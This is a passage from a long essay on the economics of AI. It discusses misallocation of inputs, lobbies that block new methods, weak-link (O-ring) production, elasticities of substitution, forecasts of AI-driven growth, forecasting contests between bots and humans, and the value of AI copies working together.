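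Since even the United States is far from the ideal, Hsieh and Klenow asked what China and India would gain by reducing their spread to the American level. They estimated that manufacturing TFP would rise by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. Output would rise by more than TFP, because firms would buy more machines as they became more productive. A 59 percent rise in India's TFP could eventually raise its manufacturing output by 153 percent. In lecture slides, Klenow (2022) equates the TFP gains to about half of China's gap with the United States in manufacturing TFP and a third of India's.

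Some of the spread comes from government policy. Revenue productivity was about 41 percent lower in China's state-owned plants than in private ones, which is consistent with subsidies keeping them going. The narrowing of this gap between 1998 and 2005 accounted for 39 percent of the improvement in China's allocation of inputs. India is more puzzling because its estimated misallocation grew between 1991 and 1994, even though it had abolished many industrial licences in 1985 and 1991. Most of the spread in both countries has no known cause. A plant's ownership, age, size and region together explain less than 5 percent of the variance in India and less than 10 percent in China.

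Bad data could explain part of the rest, because misreported sales or machinery can look like misallocation. Hsieh and Klenow tested for this in several ways and called the results inconclusive. In *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (2021), Mark Bils, Klenow and Cian Ruane look at how a plant's revenue changes when its inputs change, which helps distinguish constrained plants from those with faulty records. They estimate that correcting for errors lowers the potential gain from reallocation by 20 percent in India and 60 percent in the United States.

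The American correction is larger, so India still shows more misallocation than the United States. Applying both cuts to Hsieh and Klenow's figures lowers India's gain from full efficiency from 128 to 102 percent and the American gain from 43 to 17 percent. India's gain from reaching American efficiency then rises from 59 to about 73 percent. However, Martin Rotemberg and Kirk White found that US Census Bureau staff correct many implausible answers, and that the original answers vary much more than the corrected ones. India's data do not get the same corrections, so some of the difference between the two countries may come from cleaner American records.

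### Groups that profit from older methods

Besides misallocating inputs among firms, institutions can stop firms from using better methods. Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott argue in *Barriers to Riches* (2000) that poor countries have low TFP because groups with a stake in existing methods block better ones. In *Monopoly Rights* (1999), they model an industry in which the workers and other suppliers attached to the current method have a legal monopoly on serving the firms that use it. These suppliers set high prices and work inefficiently. A firm with a better method stays out because it would have to spend heavily to overcome their resistance. Parente and Prescott calculate that abolishing such monopolies could roughly triple output with no extra inputs. The figure comes from a model, but workers behaved similarly in the strike at Bombay's mills.

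Such a barrier can last even when almost everyone would be better off without it. Suppose a ban on automatic looms is worth $2,000 a year to each of 10,000 weavers, or $20 million in all, and costs each of 50 million customers $1 a year. The country loses $30 million a year on balance. But the weavers will campaign to keep the ban, and each customer has too little at stake to campaign against it. According to Econlib, Olson found that many lobbies won restrictions on competition that cost everyone else more than the lobbies gained, and he argued that a country with many such lobbies grows more slowly.

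The customers could in principle pay the weavers $2,500 a year each to give up the ban, and both sides would gain. But the weavers would have to trust the government to keep paying after the new looms arrived and they lost their power to object. GM's workers had similar reasons to doubt their managers' promises.

### What AI could change

An AI that advises a firm cannot make a court enforce a contract or a banker lend to a stranger. In the two-mill example, suppose that AI raises the better mill's output from 20 × √inputs to 30 × √inputs. Under the bad bank, the mill is stuck with 36 units of input, and total output rises from 200 metres to 260. Under the good bank, inputs can move freely, and total output rises from 224 metres to 316 because the better mill also expands. The bad bank therefore cuts the gain from AI by about a third, from 92 metres to 60, but the gain is still large.

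AI might also improve banks, courts and tax offices. The World Bank reports that public administration has more tasks suited to generative AI than other sectors, especially in poorer countries. Tax authorities are among the more advanced users, with chatbots for taxpayers and enforcement tools for auditors. In a simulation with Italian tax returns, Marco Battaglini and colleagues found that replacing the least productive tenth of audits with ones chosen by an algorithm could raise detected evasion by up to 38 percent.

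In a field experiment in Senegal, however, tax audits picked by a simple risk-scoring formula uncovered far less evasion than those picked by inspectors. Pierre Bachas, Anne Brockmeyer and colleagues report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that each method picked half of a year's audits, and that inspectors were less likely to carry out the formula's. The inspectors knew things about local firms that were not in the tax office's data. A current AI model would do better than a simple formula, but it would work from the same records. Data problems are the most common barrier to AI in government, according to the World Bank.

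There is little evidence on how well AI works in public services. The World Bank reports that AI tutoring has improved learning in several countries. But only 0.2 percent of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Algorithms that used mobile phone data to find poor households in Bangladesh were not accurate enough to decide who should get help. The World Bank also warns that governments often keep paying more for technology that gets worse, and advises them to keep control of the AI systems they buy.

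AI can make a government more capable without making it better. Extra tax revenue can pay for courts or enrich the ruler's relatives. AI that helps a state find tax evaders will also help it find critics, and the World Bank expects AI to strengthen states for better or worse. The countries with the most to gain from better institutions often have rulers who profit from bad ones, and those rulers will decide how the state uses AI.

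AI could also help voters. Olson treats knowledge of which policies work as a public good, because someone who spends a month studying trade policy does all the work and gets almost none of the benefit. An AI that answers policy questions in a minute removes most of that work. But the weavers would also have AI, and could use it to write better arguments for the ban. The World Bank notes that the number of American firms lobbying on AI has risen rapidly since 2018.

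Most of these obstacles are smaller in rich countries, where a firm that finds a better method can usually borrow, hire and take customers from its rivals. Olson observed that capital goes to countries whose institutions allow a good return, even when poorer countries have far less capital. Investment in AI will probably follow the same pattern, so rich countries may gain most from it, at least at first.

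## Weak links and the limits on returns to intelligence

A carmaker with honest courts, willing lenders and an otherwise excellent car can still fail because the brakes don't work or the company's accounts are wrong. In much production, one bad step destroys the value of the good ones. Economists' models of such production give the most direct estimates of how much extra thinking is worth when everything else stays the same.

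### Mistakes that multiply

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after launching in cold weather that made its O-rings, a kind of rubber seal, malfunction. Thousands of other components had worked. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, treated the accident as an extreme case of something common. In Kremer's model a product goes through n tasks. Each worker has a skill q between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. The skills multiply:

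output = k^α × (q1 × q2 × … × qn) × n × B

Here k is capital, α is its exponent, as in Klenow's equation, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes.

Small differences in skill compound when a product requires many tasks. If a chair goes through ten tasks and every worker preserves 99 percent of its value, the finished chair keeps 90 percent. If every worker preserves 90 percent, it keeps only 35 percent. Workers who are 10 percent better at each step produce 2.6 times as much. They also get more machinery, because they waste less of what the machines make. If capital's share of income is a third, this widens the gap in output to about 4.2 times.

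In this model, quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Skilled workers also end up working with each other. Suppose two workers have a skill of 0.9 and two have 0.5, and each firm needs a pair. Pairing workers of equal skill gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 units of output, while mixing them gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A firm that already has one good worker gains the most from hiring a second, so it will outbid other firms. Kremer thinks this helps explain why secretaries at major law firms earn more than secretaries at local ones.

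Kremer also used the model to interpret Clark's cotton mills, where a worker in New England did the work of nearly six in India or China. With ten tasks, a skill gap of about 20 percent at each would produce that difference. But Kremer accepts that every pattern the model fits could have other causes, and strikes by Bombay workers to avoid tending more machines suggest a cause other than mistakes.

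In the ten-task factory where each worker preserves 90 percent of the product's value, an AI that did one task perfectly would raise output by 11 percent. The model allows no larger gain from a single task, because it caps quality at perfection. Raising all ten tasks to 99 percent would raise output 2.6-fold, so improving every task matters far more than perfecting one. The cap fits work that consists of avoiding defects better than it fits design, since a superhuman designer might come up with a chair worth more than a flawless copy of the current one.

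Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford (not Garett Jones, who studied national IQ), applied similar reasoning to firms that supply each other in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011). Goods bought from other firms make up about half the value of what firms sell. If power stations become less efficient, steel costs more, and so do the machines that power stations need. In the simplest version, a 1 percent loss of productivity at every firm lowers the economy's output by 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 percent, so a country whose firms are all half as productive makes a quarter as much.

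Weak links add to the loss when a firm cannot replace the missing input with more of something else. An earlier draft, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, showed that a model with these features can easily generate 50-fold income gaps between countries. This means the features could explain the real gaps, but it does not show that they do. Links between firms can also limit or multiply the gains from AI. A firm in a poor country that adopts an excellent AI model still buys its electricity and parts from firms that have not. But if AI made every firm 10 percent more productive, the same arithmetic would raise total output by 21 percent.

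### Unlimited thinking with nothing else changed

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning the extra output from a little more cognitive ability with everything else held fixed. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from another pilot.

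Amodei lists five limits on the returns to intelligence. Some processes take time, so cells need days to grow however clever the biologist is, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data can be scarce, as in particle physics, where there are too few accelerator results to choose between the many theories. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow people down, and an AI with good values would respect many of those constraints. Physics also sets limits, such as how many transistors fit on a chip. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by designing a test in a dish that replaces one on animals.

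Economists can calculate the extreme case, in which AI does some tasks without limit and nothing else changes. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If planning becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to timber and furniture makers respond by using about 5 percent more planning for each plank, σ is 0.5. Suppose output Y depends on thinking T and everything else E:

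Y^ρ = a × T^ρ + b × E^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The constants a and b set how important each input is. In a competitive market, the share of income that goes to thinking, s, equals the first term divided by Y^ρ. The second term is therefore (1 − s) × Y^ρ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so T^ρ shrinks to zero as thinking becomes unlimited, and only the second term remains:

(new Y)^ρ = (1 − s) × Y^ρ

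Taking the root of both sides gives the gain:

new Y / Y = (1 − s)^(−σ / (1 − σ))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea of weak links to software, which is about 2 percent of American output. The table shows the factor by which output would rise for software and for a broader set of thinking tasks that earn 30 percent of income.

| Tasks in unlimited supply | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
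|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 percent of income | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Thinking tasks, 30 percent of income | 1.09 | 1.43 | 4.2 |
| The same 30 percent, with the freed workers doing other tasks | 1.56 | 2.04 | 5.9 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinite software would make the country about 2 percent richer. For the broader set of tasks, unlimited thinking could add 9 percent to output or quadruple it, depending on σ. If σ is 1 or higher, the gain has no limit.

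The formula holds all other inputs fixed, which leaves the people who used to do the thinking idle. The last row instead assumes that they move to the remaining tasks and are as useful there as the inputs already in place. The inputs to those tasks then grow by a factor of 1/0.7, and so does output. Retraining a programmer as an electrician takes time, so the middle row is closer to the short run and the last row to the long run.

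A value of σ = 0.5 is natural for work done in sequence, as a laboratory example shows. If scientists spend 30 days of a 100-day project thinking and 70 waiting for cells to grow, instant thinking cuts the project to 70 days. The laboratory then works 1.43 times as fast, which matches the table. But a better scientist might also think of an experiment that needs only 35 days of growth, and the laboratory would then work almost three times as fast. The formula leaves out this gain because, in it, better thinking does not improve how people use the other inputs.

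### What economists know about σ

Most published estimates of the elasticity of substitution measure how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues that arrives at 0.3, as well as estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 in a 2025 paper by Young. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, because when machines get cheaper, firms also use them to take over tasks from people, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap than the tasks themselves are. They settle on 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks.

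They also point to American businesses' spending on computers. Computing power has grown enormously since the 1970s, but the share of income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have bought enough more of them to raise that share. This is fairly good evidence that σ was below 1 for computers, but weaker evidence about machines that can do most of what office workers do, which computers could not do until recently.

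Elasticities of substitution from 0.3 to 0.7 imply that unlimited thinking in tasks earning 30 percent of income would raise output by 17 to 130 percent. None of these studies measured the elasticity between thinking and everything else. Their estimates also come from ordinary changes in prices and quantities, whereas the formula extrapolates to an infinite supply of thinking.

The largest doubt is whether past elasticities still apply once people can redesign the work. An economist studying American factories in 1900, before owners rebuilt them around electric motors, would have concluded that cheap electric power was worth little. Elasticities measured over a few years therefore probably understate what thinking can replace over several decades. It is unclear how much AI could speed up that redesign, since most of the delay in the factories came from waiting for old buildings to wear out.

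When σ is low, thinking's share of income in the formula falls towards zero as thinking becomes abundant, and the income goes to the owners of inputs that are still scarce. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones argues that weak links in general earn high returns because they are scarce. A company with a superior AI could earn a lot while rivals had nothing like it. If several companies sold equally good models, competition would pass most of the benefit to their customers and to the electricians, landowners and chip makers whose contribution AI could not replace.

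### Research with an unlimited supply of geniuses

Better thinking should be most valuable in research, where ideas are the product. Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that having many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of these discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing.

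Both observations have other explanations. Scientists who make one big discovery get more money, better students and better equipment, which help them make the next one. Some of the 25 years went into experiments that worked out what CRISPR does in bacteria, and no one could have skipped those experiments by thinking harder.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to calculate how much faster research could go. (He is a third economist named Jones, at Northwestern University.) The answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how badly the remaining tasks hold up the rest. For machines that are infinitely good at everything they do, the speed-up is

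speed-up = (h × (1 − s))^(−1 / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of research spending that goes to machines and h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people would still do. The exponent is larger than in the earlier formula because the laboratory can spend what it saves on the tasks that hold it up. A single firm can do the same by hiring electricians away from other firms. A whole economy has only so many electricians, so it may gain less from the same AI than one firm would.

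About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. With s at a third and σ at 0.5, the fastest possible research compared with today's is:

| What AI does infinitely well | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 times |
| All of the tasks machines already do | 2.25 times |
| Those and a quarter of today's human tasks | 4 times |
| Those and 90 percent of today's human tasks | 225 times |

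For small improvements, the marginal return to machine intelligence equals the machines' share of spending. At a share of about 30 percent, machines that are 10 percent better at their current tasks speed up research by about 3 percent. The share falls as the machines get better, because the laboratory needs to spend less on them.

Benjamin Jones concludes that a tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that human researchers now do. Below that share, even the millions of tireless geniuses that Amodei imagines would fall short. Above it, the more tasks AI takes over, the less extreme its intelligence needs to be. To reach a tenfold speed-up, machines must become about 100 times as productive if AI does 60 percent of the human tasks, but only 10 times as productive if it does 80 percent.

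There is some direct evidence for a σ of 0.5. Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and estimated how a team's results depend on its members' individual abilities. In the median field, σ was close to 0.5, and in every field the weakest members mattered more than a simple average would imply. But the study compared human colleagues, who differ much less in ability than a human and a very capable machine.

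Charles Jones points out in a talk that inverting the large matrices behind a modern statistical study would take an economist a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced millions of times faster. The argument holds for narrow tools. As Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the paper version of the talk, people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI that made those decisions well would remove that weak link.

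Amodei and Benjamin Jones disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Amodei pictures an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to run them. Jones's model also predicts an enormous acceleration when AI does nearly all the work. They differ over how many tasks AI can't take over, which varies by field. Pure mathematics and software design are almost all thinking, but drug development includes long trials on patients, and particle physics needs accelerators.

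Faster laboratory research also does not speed up the whole economy by the same amount, because the slowest-improving industries hold back overall growth. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, but he thinks modest gains would still matter a great deal. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would rise about 50-fold in 150 years instead of roughly 15-fold.

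### A forecast built on weak links

Jones and Tonetti used the weak-link model to work out how much past growth came from automation and then ran it forward. Production in their model needs a fixed set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper, so at the moment of the switch the two cost the same and the firm gains nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and people hardly do. A college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing an essay today than in 1950. This gives

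TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

where the baseline is the growth that would have happened if machines had improved only as fast as people. For American business from 1950 to 2023, they put the baseline at −0.1 percent a year at most, capital's share at 35 percent, and the machines' advantage at 3.6 percentage points or more. Since −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 is about 1.2, this accounts for all of the actual TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year. They estimate that if firms had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, at least 87 percent of that growth would have disappeared, however good those machines became.

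The weakest part of the accounting is its measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, how far machines had taken them over. By the tool's estimates, the automated share for business as a whole rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation proceeded at half the pace the tool reported, the machines' minimum advantage drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the accounting no longer shows that machines drove growth.

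The forecast adds a feedback loop in which automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. In the slow scenario, machines keep improving at the pace American business has since 1950. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. Whether the last 3 percent of tasks can ever be automated makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

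In the fast scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Since that is impossible, the date is better read as the time when something outside the model would have to limit growth. The starting rate is already about twice the usual US growth rate, so the economy has not followed this path so far.

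These dates come from the March 2026 version, which carries a warning that the numbers may change. They had changed by the May slides, where growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 percent in 2040 and the slow scenario is almost the same. If the data constrained the fast scenario well, two months of revisions should not have shifted it by a third, so it is best read as an illustration.

Charles Jones expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and warns that weak links could cause AI's harms to arrive before its benefits. Many readers nonetheless take him to be playing down AI. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on his essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, emphasizes the delay in AI's effects on growth.

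Critics object mainly to the model's assumptions about speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that an economist could have written the model's main parts ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks on a fixed schedule, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Coey also suggests that AI may make research more productive and may help people do the bottleneck tasks better instead of replacing them, and that the model should include digital workers, whose number can grow much faster than the human population.

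Firms have always had reason to remove their bottlenecks, and the historical data already include whatever success they had. Directed research would therefore justify a faster forecast only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove than they used to be. Likewise, the model already counts digital workers as machines, so adding them changes little unless they take over tasks faster than earlier machines did. Coey's point that AI could help people with the remaining tasks is stronger. In the model, a machine does a whole task or none of it, which rules out an AI that helps an electrician find a fault in half the time. Coey has not built an alternative model and concedes that suggesting changes is much easier than building one.

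Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fast scenario. He notes that the data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. He also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This goes too far, because σ would still determine how much a shortage of energy or land held back production. But replacing labour as the weak link would allow much faster growth, because machines can build more power stations but can't produce more people.

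Another growth model supports him on the importance of speed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth explodes within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement between these forecasts is about how fast automation will advance, and productivity data from before general-purpose AI cannot settle that.

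### Thinking and doing

The tasks that resist automation longest may be those that require someone to be physically present. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work can be done remotely, and a physical sector, whose work must be done in person. Classroom teaching, surgery and arguing a case in court all count as physical, however much thinking they involve. In their model, total output combines the two sectors with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the returns to intelligence level off however fast AI improves.

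Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, wanted to reduce the disagreement between their fields to one number, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work. If the two are complements, AI brings bounded gains, as most economists expect. If thinking can readily replace physical work, output can keep growing with AI alone, even if the physical sector doesn't grow. For the elasticity, they used Oberfield and Raval's estimate for capital and labour in manufacturing, which are a different pair of inputs.

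They also cite Keuschnigg's finding that ability levels off among Sweden's top earners, but the Finnish and Norwegian records show no plateau.

Output can still grow a lot before returns to intelligence saturate. Kording and Marinescu note that about 60 percent of workers could work remotely at the height of the pandemic. If the intelligence sector earned half of all income and σ lay between 0.5 and 0.7, unlimited thinking would raise output by a factor of 2 to 5. In their model's baseline, automation first raises wages because people produce more, then lowers them as workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off instead of falling.

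Whether the physical sector stays a limit depends largely on robots. Charles Jones and Tonetti give examples of work they expect people to do for at least several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey thinks robots will match a typical person at general labour by around 2030. He thinks their software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more computing power and data, and that the remaining hardware problems are fairly ordinary engineering. He doubts that economic growth requires the jobs robots still can't do.

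Self-driving cars are a reason for caution. Charles Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran its 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, and driving is a narrower job than general labour. But engineers developed most of that technology before general-purpose AI existed, so the next physical skill could take much less time. McCluskey's evidence for 2030 is mostly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests, which he assumes will carry over to physical work.

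Even a robot that could do any job would first have to be manufactured in large numbers. Replacing a tenth of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take 16 million robots if each did one person's work, plus the motors, batteries and electricity to run them. Early on, people and existing factories would have to build them. A superior AI could design a better robot quickly, but factories would still need time to produce it.

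## Where AI differs from a more skilled human

The evidence on consultants, managers and migrants is about people, whose abilities fall within a fairly narrow range and who can each be in only one place. It may not apply to an AI that thinks better than any person has, or that works in ways no person can, for example as thousands of identical copies.

### Whether good thinking has a ceiling

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI's abilities, thinks that clever people are already close enough to the limit of intelligence that further gains would be small. In posts that Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns information into correct conclusions, and no mind can get more out of the information than it contains. Machines also have more speed and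 memory, but Chollet argues that people can get most of these advantages from notebooks and computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, make a similar argument about forecasting. They think that much of the error in predicting events such as elections is irreducible, because the events are partly random, and that trained people are already near the limit. A standard way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The average score is then

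expected error = p × (1 − p) + (p − q)²

where p is the event's probability given all the available information, and q is the forecast. If p is 0.7 and a good forecaster says 0.6, the expected error is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would still score 0.21, less than 5 percent better.

This ceiling is not entirely fixed, because p depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who thinks to check a record that everyone else has overlooked can lower the first term as well as the second. But the formula shows how a much better mind could make only slightly better predictions.

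Recent forecasting contests are consistent with the idea of a ceiling but do not prove it. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments between AI bots and professional human forecasters. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. On the tournament's logarithmic scale, this means the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18 percent less probability. The deficit was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Still, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

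In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found a tie, with several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using these older predictions as the baseline, although the company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. The objection does not apply to live contests such as the summer Metaculus Cup, where bots held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

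If people were already near the limit, AI would catch up with them and then stop improving. Two seasons with a near-zero gap between bots and professionals are too few to tell whether this has happened, because a bot that was going to overtake the professionals would also have to match them first. Better evidence for a limit comes from ForecastBench questions that gave forecasters the current prediction market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, as of August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price and would have improved by copying it, while none of the 527 forecasters on the site had demonstrably beaten it. We would expect this if the price already reflected nearly everything predictable. However, a test that corrects for comparing 527 forecasters at once can easily miss a small real advantage.

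Most of these questions are about what will happen, but a manager usually needs to know what will happen if the firm does something, such as cutting its prices. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still consider AI worse than the top superforecasters at such conditional questions but expect it to improve gradually. Parity in the contests therefore overstates how good AI is at the predictions that would help a firm most.

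Mathematics has no irreducible error, because the axioms contain everything needed to settle most questions that mathematicians ask. AI has gone furthest beyond people there. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters had said that summer that AI had a 5 percent chance of solving one of them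 in 2026.

These results show that in some fields human thinking is not close to the limit. AI's advantage was uneven even within mathematics. In June the best model solved only six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test described in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), and models have improved since.

The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, suggests why fields differ. Mathematics, coding and most administrative work are fairly predictable, and their answers are easy to check. Most other things depend on complex systems, where a better reasoner still has to wait for new facts. In a chair factory, an AI might therefore find a cutting pattern that no engineer would have thought of, but predict next year's fashion in chairs hardly better than the sales manager.

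Smith thinks some of the apparent randomness may be order too complicated for people to see. Linguists never found simple laws that explained how people communicate, but AI models learned to write fluently from enormous amounts of text. Smith suspects that economies or some materials may follow similarly complex patterns, which he calls cloud laws. People could not find such a pattern by working together if none of them could hold it in mind or explain it to a colleague. The idea is speculative, because language is the only clear example Smith gives.

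### The value of copies

Even if Chollet is right, Smith expects large gains from AI because people can copy it. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, whereas a country can use part of its output to build data centres and run more AI. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. He argues that this advantage has little to do with whether AI is smarter than people.

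The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a related distinction between intelligence as an individual's cognitive ability and intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spaceship to the Moon requires the second kind, which belongs to a whole economy with its tools and specialised workers.

Vinding uses the distinction to contrast two models of growth. In the first, individual ability is by far the main bottleneck, so growth explodes soon after machines surpass people. In the second, ability is one bottleneck among many, including energy and manufacturing, and growth roughly follows its existing trend. Vinding favours the second model. People's brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, so economic growth since then must have come mostly from tools and culture. Computers have also been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, yet world economic growth slowed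 from over 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s.

The slowdown is weak evidence, as Vinding accepts. Computers could do only a few kinds of thinking during those decades, and population growth was slowing too. The point about brains is stronger, but it counts against the value of individual ability, not the value of copies. By Vinding's account, there were thousands of times as many people in 1500 as in 20,000 BC, and there are many more now. Having more minds working together was part of what made the economy more capable, and copies of an AI would add more minds. Vinding's other bottlenecks would still apply, for the same reasons that weak links limit the returns to thinking.

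Copies are also getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, because chips improve by about 1.5 times and algorithms by about 3 times. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years. More chips are also being built, and the total amount of thinking that the world's computers can do grows about tenfold a year. These are extrapolations, and newer models may use up some of the savings by needing more computing power. But if these trends hold, firms that can't afford today's best AI will be able to buy it fairly soon, and so will their competitors.

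Copies of an AI model would also avoid some of the problems that limited the benefits of good advice in the management experiments. The Indian mills often dropped a practice when a manager left, and the practices hardly spread to other firms. Copies of a model share the same weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and can give each other all their notes and files. If one copy works out how to keep a loom running, a copy in another mill can start with everything the first one recorded, provided the owners allow it. The first copy cannot pass on what it could not record, such as how the loom feels when it is about to jam.

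An AI can also do some of the work it recommends. The owners in the Nigerian trial gained more when someone did their bookkeeping than when someone taught them to do it, and AI agents can now do many such tasks on a computer. They can also work quickly. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Agents cannot do physical work such as repairing a loom, so for now this advantage applies mainly to office work and software.

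More copies do not always make up for lower quality. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the ten best bots almost matched them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the same point about research. The usual growth models add up researchers' efforts, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli rightly finds this implausible.

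### How well copies work together

Large groups of people are hard to organise, which is one reason a single company does not employ everyone. Whether AI copies would have the same trouble is the subject of a model by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*. They work at Google DeepMind, and they describe the model's results as scenarios and not forecasts. It separates competence, or how well a firm's members do the tasks, from coordination, or how well they work together. In a simple version with m workers,

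output per worker = L × e^(1.75 × m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

L is the firm's competence and c is the average coordination of its members. The middle term rises as workers specialise, but it levels off. If c is below 1, the last term falls as the firm grows, because people have more colleagues to keep informed. Output per worker is therefore highest at

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

Competence does not appear in this formula. Doubling it doubles every worker's output but leaves the best firm size unchanged. Coordination changes that size a great deal. The best firm has 6 workers when c is 0.75, about 16 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, output per worker keeps rising however large the firm gets. If AI reached that level, then in the model a single giant firm would take over any market with enough demand, even if its AI had only modest skill at the tasks.

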